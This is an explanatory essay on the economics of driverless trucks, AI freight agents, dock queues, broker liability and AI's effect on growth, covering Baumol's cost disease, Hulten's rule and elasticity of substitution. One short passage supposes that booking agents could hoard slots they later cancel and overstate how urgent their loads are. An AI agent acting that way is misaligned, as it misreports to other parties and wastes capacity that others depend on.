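However, an hour of waiting costs a busy driverless truck more in lost earnings than one with a driver. At $2 a mile and 40 mph, a truck earns about $80 per hour of driving, before fuel and other running costs. A human driver may be unable to use an hour saved at a warehouse, but a driverless truck can use it whenever another load and an open dock are available. Waiting therefore matters much more when demand is high than when freight is scarce, and high demand is also when extra capacity would be worth most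 to the economy.

### Work that still needs people

A truck driver does more than steer. Before a trip, the driver checks the tires, lights, brakes and load. To couple a trailer, someone backs the tractor under it, locks the two together, connects the air and electrical lines by hand and winds up the trailer's support legs. Someone also has to fill the tank and, at many sites, sign for the goods.

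A terminal can give these jobs to a small crew that serves many trucks. If inspecting, fuelling and coupling take one person 45 minutes per load, human work on the highway leg falls from almost 11 hours to less than one. But the crew has to be there when the truck arrives, and a missing technician at three in the morning delays it just as a closed dock would. In the direct model there may be no crew, so the carrier has to persuade the customer's staff to connect the air lines, and the two companies have to agree who is liable if someone does it badly.

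Roadside inspection also has to change, because a driverless truck has nobody aboard to answer an officer's questions or work the brakes. Kodiak is working on enhanced inspections for driverless trucks with PrePass, whose service lets approved trucks pass weigh stations without stopping, according to Guthrie (2026), in *PrePass, Kodiak AI collaborate to advance safe, scalable driverless trucking nationwide*. The general idea is that trained staff inspect the truck thoroughly before it leaves, so officers have less reason to stop it on the way.

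Driving logs also have to change, because they exist to record a person's hours. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, the fleet-software company Samsara has added a tool that marks the stretches driven by software, so that carriers can file them without assigning the time to any driver.

Breakdowns are harder to plan for. When a truck stops on the shoulder, its driver normally sets out warning triangles, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. A federal waiver lets Aurora use flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. A technician still has to drive out to change a tire or reconnect a loose air line. On the 600 miles between Fort Worth and El Paso, the nearest one may be hours away. Dust storms on the same route can cut visibility within minutes. Aurora had to test its system against them before it removed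 the driver, and it designed the truck to slow down in one.

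## Why do trucks keep waiting, and could AI agents or robots end it?

Warehouses already know they can shorten a queue of trucks by hiring another crew or spreading out appointments. Many do too little of either, because the company that could shorten the wait usually bears little of its cost.

### Who pays for the wait?

A warehouse pays its dock workers by the hour, but it pays for a truck's time only if the carrier charges a detention fee, usually after two free hours. In ATRI's survey, 94.5 percent of carriers at least sometimes charged such fees in 2023, up from 79.8 percent in 2018. But carriers billed for 75 percent of detention incidents, and customers paid only 55 percent of those bills. For dry vans, carriers collected a fee for 43.5 percent of incidents.

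Carriers have several reasons not to bill for a wait. The driver may have arrived slightly late, which can cancel the right to a fee however long the wait was. The amount may be too small to bother with, or the carrier may not want to annoy an important customer.

Detention fees are also low. The median dry-van fee was $50 an hour, while a truck on the road earned about $100 an hour before fuel surcharges. Between 2018 and 2023, carriers raised their fees by a median of 3 percent, although the hourly cost of trucking rose 21.4 percent. By ATRI's figures, detention costs a dry-van carrier about $8,900 per truck each year, including pay for the waiting driver, and fees recover $3,765.

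Competition puts limited pressure on slow warehouses. Carriers could refuse their loads or charge them more, but dry-van carriers told ATRI that a customer would have to detain them at half of all stops before they would stop hauling for it. ATRI also found that many customers did not know how much detention happened at their own sites. A receiver often has no contract with the carrier, because the shipper or a broker hired the truck.

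### A warehouse chooses its crews

To see how much the price of waiting matters, suppose twelve trucks arrive at a warehouse at seven in the morning. Each crew unloads one truck an hour and costs $400 for an eight-hour shift. The warehouse needs at least two crews to finish within the shift, and with two, the last pair of trucks waits five hours before unloading begins.

The table shows the daily cost of each choice under three prices for waiting. The first is what a warehouse can expect to pay today, which is $50 an hour after the second hour, collected 43.5 percent of the time. The second is the same fee, always collected. The third is $100 for every hour of waiting, including the first two, which are now free.

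| Crews | Wages | Total hours of waiting | Hours beyond the free period | Wages plus today's fees | Wages plus fees always paid | Wages plus $100 per hour of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $800 | 30 | 20 | **$1,235** | $1,800 | $3,800 |
| 3 | $1,200 | 18 | 9 | $1,396 | **$1,650** | $3,000 |
| 4 | $1,600 | 12 | 4 | $1,687 | $1,800 | **$2,800** |
| 5 | $2,000 | 9 | 2 | $2,044 | $2,100 | $2,900 |

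The warehouse hires two crews if waiting is free, and it still hires two at today's fees. A third crew would pay for itself only if the expected fee exceeded about $36 an hour, which means carriers would have to collect the $50 hourly fee for roughly 73 percent of incidents. The warehouse would hire three crews if carriers always collected the $50, and four if they always collected $100 an hour.

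The $100 price is right only when the truck could otherwise be earning money. When freight is scarce, a waiting hour costs the carrier closer to the $51 that ATRI's expense figures imply, and three crews then give the lowest combined cost for the warehouse and the carriers. So some waiting makes economic sense, and a dock with no queue would probably have too many workers.

The cheapest remedy in this example is to spread out arrivals. If two trucks arrived every hour from seven until noon, two crews could unload all twelve without any wait. But some carriers told ATRI that they arrive early to be first in line. That helps one truck, though if every truck does it, the queue just forms earlier.

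### What agents already do in freight

Much of the office work in trucking is reading documents and asking where trucks are, and software now does a good deal of it. FreightWaves' *AI moving from back office to driver's seat in trucking operations* reports that Datatruck, which sells management software to carriers and brokers, says its system reads about 10,000 shipping documents a day. The company says this takes 10 to 15 seconds per load, down from three to five minutes when a person did it. The system also searches for loads and answers brokers' questions about where a truck is and when it will arrive. According to Datatruck, a dispatcher can now look after 15 trucks instead of five. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the same executive who made them also said that AI was not yet ready to negotiate loads with brokers. Another company, project44, has introduced agents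 meant to handle procurement, scheduling and exceptions, such as a late truck.

Brokers offer better evidence, because the large ones report to investors. STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026) reports that C.H. Robinson, one of the biggest brokers in the United States, launched agents for international freight in October 2026 that cut the time to produce a quote from days to minutes. In the company's North American trucking business, each employee handled 40 percent more shipments a day in the third quarter of 2025 than at the end of 2022, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson's AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast*. That is about 13 percent a year, which is very fast for office work. AI may not explain all of the increase, because the company's annual report (C.H. Robinson, 2026) also describes an operating model based on Lean, a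 method of finding and removing waste in routine work.

The 40 percent measures shipments per employee, so it gives little idea of how much more freight moved. C.H. Robinson reports that the volume of that business grew about 3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while the Cass index of US freight shipments fell 7.2 percent. The company was therefore mostly winning business from rivals in a shrinking market. Its agents may have helped, but brokers could not all gain market share if they all had the same agents.

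Customers' savings are also limited, because a broker keeps only the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier receives. Suppose that difference is $150 on a $1,000 load and half of it pays for staff. If each employee then handles 40 percent more shipments, the saving is about $21 per load, or 2 percent of the bill.

### What agents can fix at the dock

Agents are well suited to the timing problem. As soon as a truck falls behind, the carrier's agent can ask for a later slot, and the warehouse's agent can offer the original one to a nearby truck. Warehouse customers told ATRI that they wanted better scheduling systems and more of the data that carriers already hold. An industry group, the Scheduling Standards Consortium, is working on a common format for scheduling. Agents need one less than older software did, since they can read emails and fill in web forms, but it still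 reduces errors.

Agents can also send the bills that carriers now neglect. Even if agents billed every dry-van incident and customers still paid 55 percent of the bills, the expected fee would rise only from about $22 an hour to $27.50, and the warehouse in the example above would still hire two crews. Better records might persuade some customers to pay, but a carrier that fears losing a customer has the same reason not to charge, whether a person or an agent prepares the invoice.

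An AI agent cannot add crews or doors. The two crews in the example can unload at most 16 trucks in a shift. Suppose carriers request slots for 20 trucks, the warehouse books 16, and two of those don't show up. Agents that watch for cancellations could fill both gaps and raise the day's total from 14 to 16, a gain of 14 percent. The dock would then be full, and the other four trucks would have to go elsewhere or come back the next day.

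Once every carrier has an agent watching the booking page, a faster agent only takes slots from other carriers. Competition may even waste capacity, because an agent can easily reserve three slots for one truck and cancel two at the last minute, which could leave a warehouse with a full calendar and idle docks. Asking each agent how urgent its load is would not help much, because every agent has a reason to say its load is urgent. Warehouses could respond with deposits, cancellation charges or limits on bookings per truck, but someone has to negotiate those rules and prices.

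### Trailers, prices, night shifts and robots

Drop-and-hook takes the truck out of the queue without adding dock workers. The crew can unload the trailer at any time that day, so twelve trailers arriving together no longer cause 30 hours of idle trucks. According to ATRI, drop-and-hook can still fail if the replacement trailer isn't loaded or no staff are free to direct the driver. It also requires three trailers per tractor, with one at the shipper, one on the road and one at the receiver.

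In 2005 the terminals at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach opened regular night and Saturday gates and began charging a fee on containers that trucks moved during the day. A large share of the traffic shifted to the evening, which suggests that even a modest fee can change when trucks come. But drivers also queued outside the gates in the late afternoon, waiting for the fee to end. In 2018 the terminals switched to a flat fee at all hours and relied on appointments to spread the trucks. A price that drops once a day gives drivers a reason to wait for the drop. Agents could handle a price that changes every half hour, which human dispatchers would find tiresome.

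Whether receivers open around the clock depends on wages and demand. In the example, a night shift of two crews would cost at least another $800 and double the dock's capacity to 32 trucks. That is at least $50 a truck if 16 extra trucks come and $400 if only two do. Few receivers will open at night until many carriers want to deliver then, and carriers gain less from running at night while receivers are closed. A large retailer that controls both its warehouses and its stores can coordinate night hours by itself, but smaller firms have to wait for each other.

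Robots could lower the cost of that night shift. Boston Dynamics sells a machine called Stretch that lifts loose boxes out of a trailer and puts them on a conveyor belt. The logistics company DHL said in 2025 that Stretch unloaded up to 700 boxes an hour and that DHL planned to deploy 1,000 more of the robots. At that rate, unloading a trailer of 1,400 boxes takes two hours, so the robot's main advantage is that it can keep working when crews are scarce. Much freight travels on pallets, which a forklift driver can already remove much faster. A warehouse with robots still needs floor space, and staff to deal with collapsed stacks and damaged boxes. More fundamentally, a warehouse that pays nothing for keeping trucks waiting will buy robots to replace workers, but has little reason to buy enough to end the queue.

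### Ports as a test of automated handling

Container terminals have automated cargo handling for far longer than warehouses have. Containers come in standard sizes, the site is closed to the public, and one company controls most of the equipment. If automation raised throughput easily, it should have done so there.

Early port automation disappointed operators, who had expected it to raise productivity. The International Transport Forum, a research body linked to the OECD, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consulting firm McKinsey had reported in *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) that automation cut terminals' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but also lowered their productivity by 7 to 15 percent. One reason for the lower productivity is that the cranes, yard machines and trucks depend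 on one another, so a fault in one stops the others, and experienced people are good at working around such faults.

The equipment in these studies predates the recent advances in AI. Operators of the automated terminal at Qingdao, China, have since announced record crane speeds. Better software may therefore remove the productivity penalty, but terminals replace cranes slowly, so old equipment will remain in use for years.

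On the US East and Gulf coasts, the dockworkers' contract sets a further limit. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024, with automation among the main disputes. In February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract, which expires in September 2030. It bars fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human interaction, but allows some semi-automated equipment in return for job guarantees. On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and a few terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated their yards. Both coasts have access to the same machines, so the union contracts explain part of the difference. Later bargaining could change either contract.

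An automated terminal helps trucks only if it shortens their time at the gate and in the yard. Terminal operators measure success mainly by how fast they unload ships, because shipping lines are their customers. Trucking companies are in much the same position there as at a warehouse.

### Who is liable when an agent picks the carrier?

Brokers arrange about a third of US freight, and a 2026 Supreme Court ruling increased their legal risk. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer in Illinois. The broker C.H. Robinson had booked the truck's carrier, which had a "conditional" federal safety rating after regulators found problems with driver qualifications, working hours and maintenance. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* (2026), the justices held unanimously that federal law does not block a state-law claim that a broker was negligent in choosing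 a carrier. They did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that brokers who act reasonably and choose reputable carriers should be able to defend themselves, but that consumers would bear part of the costs of lawsuits, insurance and vetting.

Two months later, a Texas jury awarded $604 million over a 2021 crash that killed a truck driver and three people in stopped traffic. The jury found the driver, the carrier and the broker, C.H. Robinson, negligent, and assigned C.H. Robinson the largest share of the responsibility (Lockridge, 2026, *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*). A judge has since confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, and C.H. Robinson is appealing. C.H. Robinson (2026) points out that the carrier had delivered nearly 270 loads for C.H. Robinson's customers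 and held a "satisfactory" rating, the highest that regulators give. The brokers' trade association adds that the jury saw safety data that brokers cannot obtain. A safety consultant quoted by Lockridge replied that public records also showed warning signs, though many of the violations he cited came after the crash.

Neither case involved an AI agent choosing a carrier, and the Supreme Court did not discuss one. But the broker owes the duty of reasonable care, and delegating the choice to software is unlikely to remove it. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to set a reasonable selection policy, document their vetting and ask carriers hard questions. An agent could do all of this for every load, more cheaply than any human team could. However, its records would also show each warning it discounted, and a flaw in its rules could affect thousands of bookings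 before anyone noticed.

Closer supervision brings a different risk, because brokers now have to oversee carriers without taking operational control of them, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026). C.H. Robinson says the jury in the Texas case wrongly treated the driver as its employee. An agent that calls a driver every hour and changes the schedule could make it easier for a jury to see the driver as the broker's employee.

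The content of the messages could also matter. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the driver told both the carrier and C.H. Robinson that he was too sick to go on. C.H. Robinson denies hearing from him. It says the carrier reported that he had stopped, and that C.H. Robinson then moved the delivery back four days without knowing he was still driving. If an agent handled every call, there would be a transcript, and a broker whose agent had received such a message would struggle to deny knowing about it.

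Brokers' caution about liability may also shrink the pool of trucks that agents can book. C.H. Robinson cites research suggesting that up to 20 percent of carriers may already be losing access to work because brokers are unsure what counts as safe. The company is campaigning for a national standard and benefits from a high estimate, but the mechanism is plausible. Nearly 90 percent of carriers have five trucks or fewer, and many have short safety records. If several large brokers' agents apply the same strict filter, a small carrier could lose most of its customers within a day. Some of the excluded carriers will be dangerous, and liability is meant to keep them out, but excluding safe ones would leave agents with fewer trucks to match with loads, however quickly they work.

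## How can a slow part of the economy hold back the whole?

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol explained why some activities keep getting more expensive even when they are run well. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily, such as manufacturing, and activities where it improves only now and then, such as teaching and live music. Five musicians playing a half-hour quintet use two and a half hours of labour, no matter how much technology improves.

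Wages connect the two groups. Suppose output per hour in factories rises by 2 percent a year and wages rise with it. The labour cost of a factory good then stays the same. But the musicians' employer has to raise pay too, or the players will eventually leave for better-paid work. Playing the quintet takes as many hours as before, so it costs 2 percent more every year and about twice as much after 35 years. This is the Baumol effect, or cost disease. Slowly improving activities take a growing share of spending, so overall growth slows.

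### Forty years of faster haulage

Suppose an economy produces nothing but delivered freight. It has 100 workers, and half of them haul loads while the other half load and unload. Every load needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output per haulage worker grows by 5 percent a year, while output per loader never changes. Baumol showed that in such an economy total output grows at the rate

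$$g = \frac{r}{1 + Ke^{rt}}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the fast activity, $t$ is the number of years, and $K$ is the number of workers in the slow activity for each worker in the fast one at the start. Here $K$ is 1.

| Year | Workers hauling | Workers loading | Loads delivered | Growth that year | Price of loading relative to hauling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2.5% | 1 |
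| 10 | 38 | 62 | 124 | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 27 | 73 | 146 | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 30 | 18 | 82 | 164 | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| 40 | 12 | 88 | 176 | 0.6% | 7.4 |

Haulage keeps improving by 5 percent a year, but fewer and fewer people work in it. Each improvement frees some haulage workers to load trailers, which is the only way to deliver more freight. Labour is the only cost, so loading's share of spending equals its share of workers, which rises from 50 to 88 percent. Output can never exceed 200 loads, the number that 100 loaders could handle if hauling took no labour.

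The slowdown depends on customers continuing to buy both the fast and the slow activity. Baumol argued that if people buy less of a slow activity as its price rises, it shrinks into a luxury or disappears, as he thought was happening to large houses with many servants and to hand-made furniture. Growth then slows much less, because few people work in that activity. He expected retailing and higher education to continue to absorb workers, because people still bought them as prices rose. Unloading is similar, since nobody can sell goods that are still in the trailer.

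By another of Baumol's tests, though, dock work looks less like music. He thought productivity stagnates where people are buying the labour itself, as in a concert or a small class. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how much labour went into making it, and a receiver neither knows nor cares how much went into unloading the pallets. By this test, nothing in the nature of unloading keeps it slow.

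Activities have often moved from the slow group to the fast one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. The estimate is rough, because they asked a language model to judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade, and it falls to 57 percent if tasks are harder to substitute than they assume. Still, it suggests that growth continued largely because firms kept automating slow tasks.

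### Small savings: cost share times cost saving

When a saving is small, one multiplication gives its effect on the whole economy. This follows from a result known as Hulten's theorem:

$$\text{gain in output} \approx \text{cost share} \times \text{cost saving}$$

If a task accounts for 5 percent of all spending and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 1 percent more with the same workers and machines. The resources the task no longer needs can be used to make something else.

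Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to the next ten years of AI by multiplying four inputs: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks that are worth handing to AI, the saving in labour costs on each, and labour's share of the total cost. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with those of Korinek and colleagues, who used a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030.

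| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
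| Points of TFP growth a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their 0.80 means a task costs 55 percent less. Multiplying their four extreme inputs gives 14.4 percent, slightly more than the 13.4 percent from their full model. The simple rule therefore starts to become less accurate when savings are large.

The tenfold gap between the two 2024 forecasts comes from differences in several inputs. Aghion and Bunel's values for the first three are 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5 times Acemoglu's, which multiply to about ten. Acemoglu's 20 percent matches a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of separate tasks.

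For the second input, Acemoglu used Svanberg and colleagues' finding that computer vision would pay for itself in only 23 percent of the tasks where firms could use it. Aghion and Bunel objected that this assumes computing prices stay constant for a decade. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the same study implies that the share would reach about 50 percent after ten years. For the third input, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested too narrow a task.

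Both forecasts rely on experiments with the AI tools of 2023 and earlier, which drafted text or code for a person to use. Agents that finish whole tasks can save more on each one, so Acemoglu's figure now looks too low. Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on which studies one believes. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that traces the savings through industries buying from each other, puts the gain between 0.25 and 0.6 points a year.

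All of these effects raise the level of output, not its long-run growth rate. Aghion and Bunel also leave out any help AI gives in producing new ideas, which could raise growth for longer. The formula holds today's cost shares fixed, so it doesn't suit a future in which a task becomes almost free.

### Large savings: the weak-link formula

For large savings, it matters how easily other tasks can make up for the ones that stay slow. Economists often describe production with a formula in which a single number, σ, measures this:

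$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Total output is $Y$, the amount of task $i$ that gets done is $Y_i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At σ = 0, firms need the tasks in fixed proportions, as in the haulage example. At σ = 1, a cheaper task keeps its old share of spending because firms buy more of it in proportion to the fall in price. When σ is below 1, its share falls.

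Jones and Tonetti ask what happens when AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves the others alone. Call the share of income that goes to the automated tasks $s$. When σ is below 1, the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative, so a term with infinite output shrinks to zero and drops out of the sum. Only the unautomated tasks remain. If $Y_0$ is their output and $\alpha_0$ their combined weight, new total output is

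$$Y_{\text{new}} = \alpha_0^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}\, Y_0$$

The weight $\alpha_0$ is hard to observe, but the income share is not. In competitive markets, the unautomated tasks earn

$$1 - s = \alpha_0 \left(\frac{Y_0}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Raising both sides to the power $\sigma/(\sigma-1)$ turns the right-hand side into $Y_{\text{new}}/Y$, so

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

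Two numbers are therefore enough to work out the gain.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | 19% more | 50% more | 238% more |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's version of AI taking over all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer can do. (Their paper gives 18 percent for σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19.) In the last row, people still do a few things, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. If σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would make the economy less than four times as large. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, because plenty of one task can then make up for a shortage of another.

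The table does not account for what the freed workers do next. Jones and Tonetti derive the formula by holding everything else fixed, so the output of the unautomated tasks does not change. In the haulage example, σ is 0 and the formula gives no gain from infinitely fast hauling, because the 50 loaders still handle 100 loads and the haulage workers sit idle. In Baumol's version, the haulage workers become loaders and output doubles.

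If all the labour and capital released by AI moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent in the formula would be $1/(1-\sigma)$ instead of $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$. At σ = 0.3, automating a third of GDP would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent, and automating 95 percent of tasks would make it 72 times as large instead of 3.6 times. The real effect is probably somewhere in between. An insurance clerk who loses their job can retrain as an electrician, but that takes years and usually requires a licence. Jones and Tonetti's fuller model of growth over time lets workers move, so the low numbers in the table describe a sudden change before anyone has found a new job.

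### What cheaper trucking would add to GDP

For-hire carriers, which haul other companies' goods, made up about 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2024. Their value added, which is what they produce minus what they buy from others, such as fuel, was $245.5 billion that year and $248.8 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* data series for truck transportation. Total US GDP in 2024 was $29.3 trillion, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation as a Share of GDP Measured as Final Demand* (2025).

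That omits companies that run their own trucks, as many large retailers do. Air Freight News' *Transportation services contributed 6.3% to U.S. GDP in 2024* (2026) puts companies' in-house transport at $405 billion, but this includes aircraft, trains and ships. Adding all of it would raise trucking's share of GDP to 2.2 percent, so the actual share is at most that. In the 2016 data behind a US Transportation Department model, in-house trucking added about nine-tenths as much value as for-hire trucking. If that ratio still holds, trucking's share of GDP today is about 1.6 percent.

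With $s$ at 1.6 percent, infinitely productive trucking would raise GDP by 0.7 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 1.6 percent if σ is 0.5. If every driver and truck also found equally useful work elsewhere, the gains would be 2.3 and 3.3 percent, respectively. Even the largest of these gains is no more than about a year or two of ordinary growth.

Real driverless trucks would do less, and the first-order rule is good enough to estimate how much less. At Aurora's price, replacing the driver and running each truck two and a half times as far could save a carrier about 39 cents a mile, or 17 percent of its costs. All spending on trucking, including fuel and other purchases, comes to roughly 3.4 percent of GDP if it bears the same relation to value added as in 2016. Only 29 percent of heavy-truck drivers in the Department's data did long-haul work, where driverless trucks have begun. The gain is then

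$$3.4\% \times 29\% \times 17\% \approx 0.17\%$$

of GDP, or about $50 billion a year. The share may be too low, since a long-haul truck probably costs more to run in a year than a local one. The saving may be too high, because closed docks and missing loads would keep many trucks from running that much.

The Transportation Department's model, published in 2021, gave a similar-sized result. One of the researchers presented it again in NBER's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025). The model includes every industry's purchases from the others, so cheaper freight lowers costs throughout the economy while workers and capital move between industries. The researchers assumed savings on drivers, on fuel (5.22 percent, from steadier and slower driving) and on trucks (45 percent off the total cost of ownership, because a truck could run all day). They also assumed that the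 equipment would cost $100,000 per truck, falling to $50,000. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *With Baseline Investment in the For-Hire Industry Projected To Reach $203 Billion* (2021) projects that equipping the trucks will push for-hire carriers' investment almost 2.5 percent above its baseline by 2050.

The researchers simulated three speeds of adoption, with driverless trucks making up 19, 48 or 75 percent of new purchases after ten years. GDP was at least 0.3 percent higher by year 30, which adds about one hundredth of a percentage point to annual growth. Workers across the economy earned $203 to $267 more a year on average. Long-haul carriers laid people off only in the fastest scenario, and never more than 11,000 in a year, because about one driver in ten already leaves the occupation each year.

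The team made these estimates in 2019 and 2020, before any company ran driverless trucks commercially on long highway routes, and some of the data were older still. The team also left out the extra local drivers that highway terminals would need. But a newer version would be unlikely to change the scale much, because trucking is a small part of GDP. The effect could be larger if very cheap freight led companies to build new kinds of business around it, which neither the model nor the formula accounts for.

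### Is σ below 1?

For a third of GDP, the gain ranges from 19 to 238 percent as σ goes from 0.3 to 0.75, so it depends as much on σ as on what AI can do. Nobody has directly measured σ between tasks across the whole economy. Economists have instead estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of about 0.3. Young puts the figure at 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval at 0.5 to 0.7.

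Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper bounds for σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use them more for the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, while σ measures only substitution between tasks. If driverless trucks became cheaper, for example, a carrier might replace some of its drivers. That would raise the measured substitution between capital and labour, although each load would still need as much loading as before. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3 as their main value and try 0.1 and 0.5 as alternatives.

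These studies observed how firms responded to fairly ordinary changes in wages and prices. The formula extrapolates their results very far, to tasks that become infinitely cheap.

Jones notes that people with a desktop computer now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. If σ were above 1, computers' share of income should have risen as computing became cheap and abundant. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, as a σ below 1 implies.

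This evidence is stronger because businesses have, since 2000, handed computers many tasks that people used to do, which should have pushed computers' share up. It fell anyway, so substitution between computing and other tasks must have been weak. But computers may be a special case, because until recently they mostly did narrow steps that were of little use without a person to set them up and check them. An AI agent that does the whole job replaces that person too, so it may remove a weak link that faster chips left in place.

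σ also need not be the same everywhere. It is close to zero between hauling a load and unloading it, but may well be above 1 between a truck and a train on the same long route. A single σ for the whole economy averages over such cases, so a low average may not apply to the tasks that AI makes cheap. On balance, the evidence supports a σ below 1 for the economy as it is now organised. It is much less informative about how quickly firms would reorganise if a large part of their work became nearly free.

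### Slow growth can still leave people much richer

Coey (2025) accepts the arithmetic of cost disease but objects to the gloomy conclusion people draw from it. He imagines an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where only code keeps getting cheaper to produce. If people can't easily replace one with the other, workers move into building houses and economic growth falls to zero. Code output is still growing rapidly, but growth statistics weight each product by its share of spending, and code has become so cheap that its share is close to nothing.

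Stagnation in this sense is therefore very different from a recession, because an economy can become enormously richer before growth stops. How much richer depends again on σ. Suppose that code and houses each take half of spending at the start, that code becomes infinitely cheap, and that workers can move freely between producing them. People end up twice as well off if they need the two in fixed proportions, four times as well off at σ = 0.5, and about a thousand times as well off at σ = 0.9, though growth falls to zero in all three cases.

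But a thousandfold gain requires many years of very fast growth, unless the statistics miss it. Coey's argument therefore answers people who infer from an eventual slowdown that AI will change little. It is weaker against economists who expect growth to stay slow throughout, because steadily slow growth usually means small gains too. He acknowledges that total growth over time is a more reasonable guide to living standards than the growth rate at the end.

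GDP leaves out some gains. Coey cites the economist William Nordhaus's work on lighting, which became vastly cheaper and better with little of the benefit appearing in GDP. New products and better quality are hard to price, and AI could produce a lot of both. GDP is less likely to leave out the benefits of cheaper freight, since lower delivery costs show up in ordinary prices.

Coey's other objection is that σ itself can change. When one activity becomes very cheap and another stays expensive, inventors have a strong reason to find substitutes for the expensive one. This has partly happened in music, Baumol's favourite example. He argued that nobody can play a quintet with fewer hours of labour, but he also noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity spectacularly. Most people now hear most of their music through recordings and broadcasts.

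Freight already has a modest substitute of this kind in drop-and-hook, but someone still has to unload the trailers. To reduce that work, warehouses would need unloading robots, or shippers would have to pack goods so that they come out of the trailer in a few large pieces. Coey concedes that some demand is for people themselves, as when an audience wants live musicians, and that no invention can replace them. Few freight receivers care whether people do the unloading.

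## Why do some forecasters expect double-digit growth?

Forecasters who expect growth of 10 percent a year or more think that machines will take over the slow activities too, and that the economy could then grow about as fast as it can build machines.

### Forecasts and scenarios

According to Moll and Imas, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". In 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase doesn't specify how often the economy would double.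 Two doublings in a decade would require growth of only about 15 percent a year.

These figures are far above what most economists expected when chatbots first spread. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and an estimate of 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Added to a 2 percent trend, these give growth of 3.5 and 4.8 percent. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress only a 14 percent chance. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

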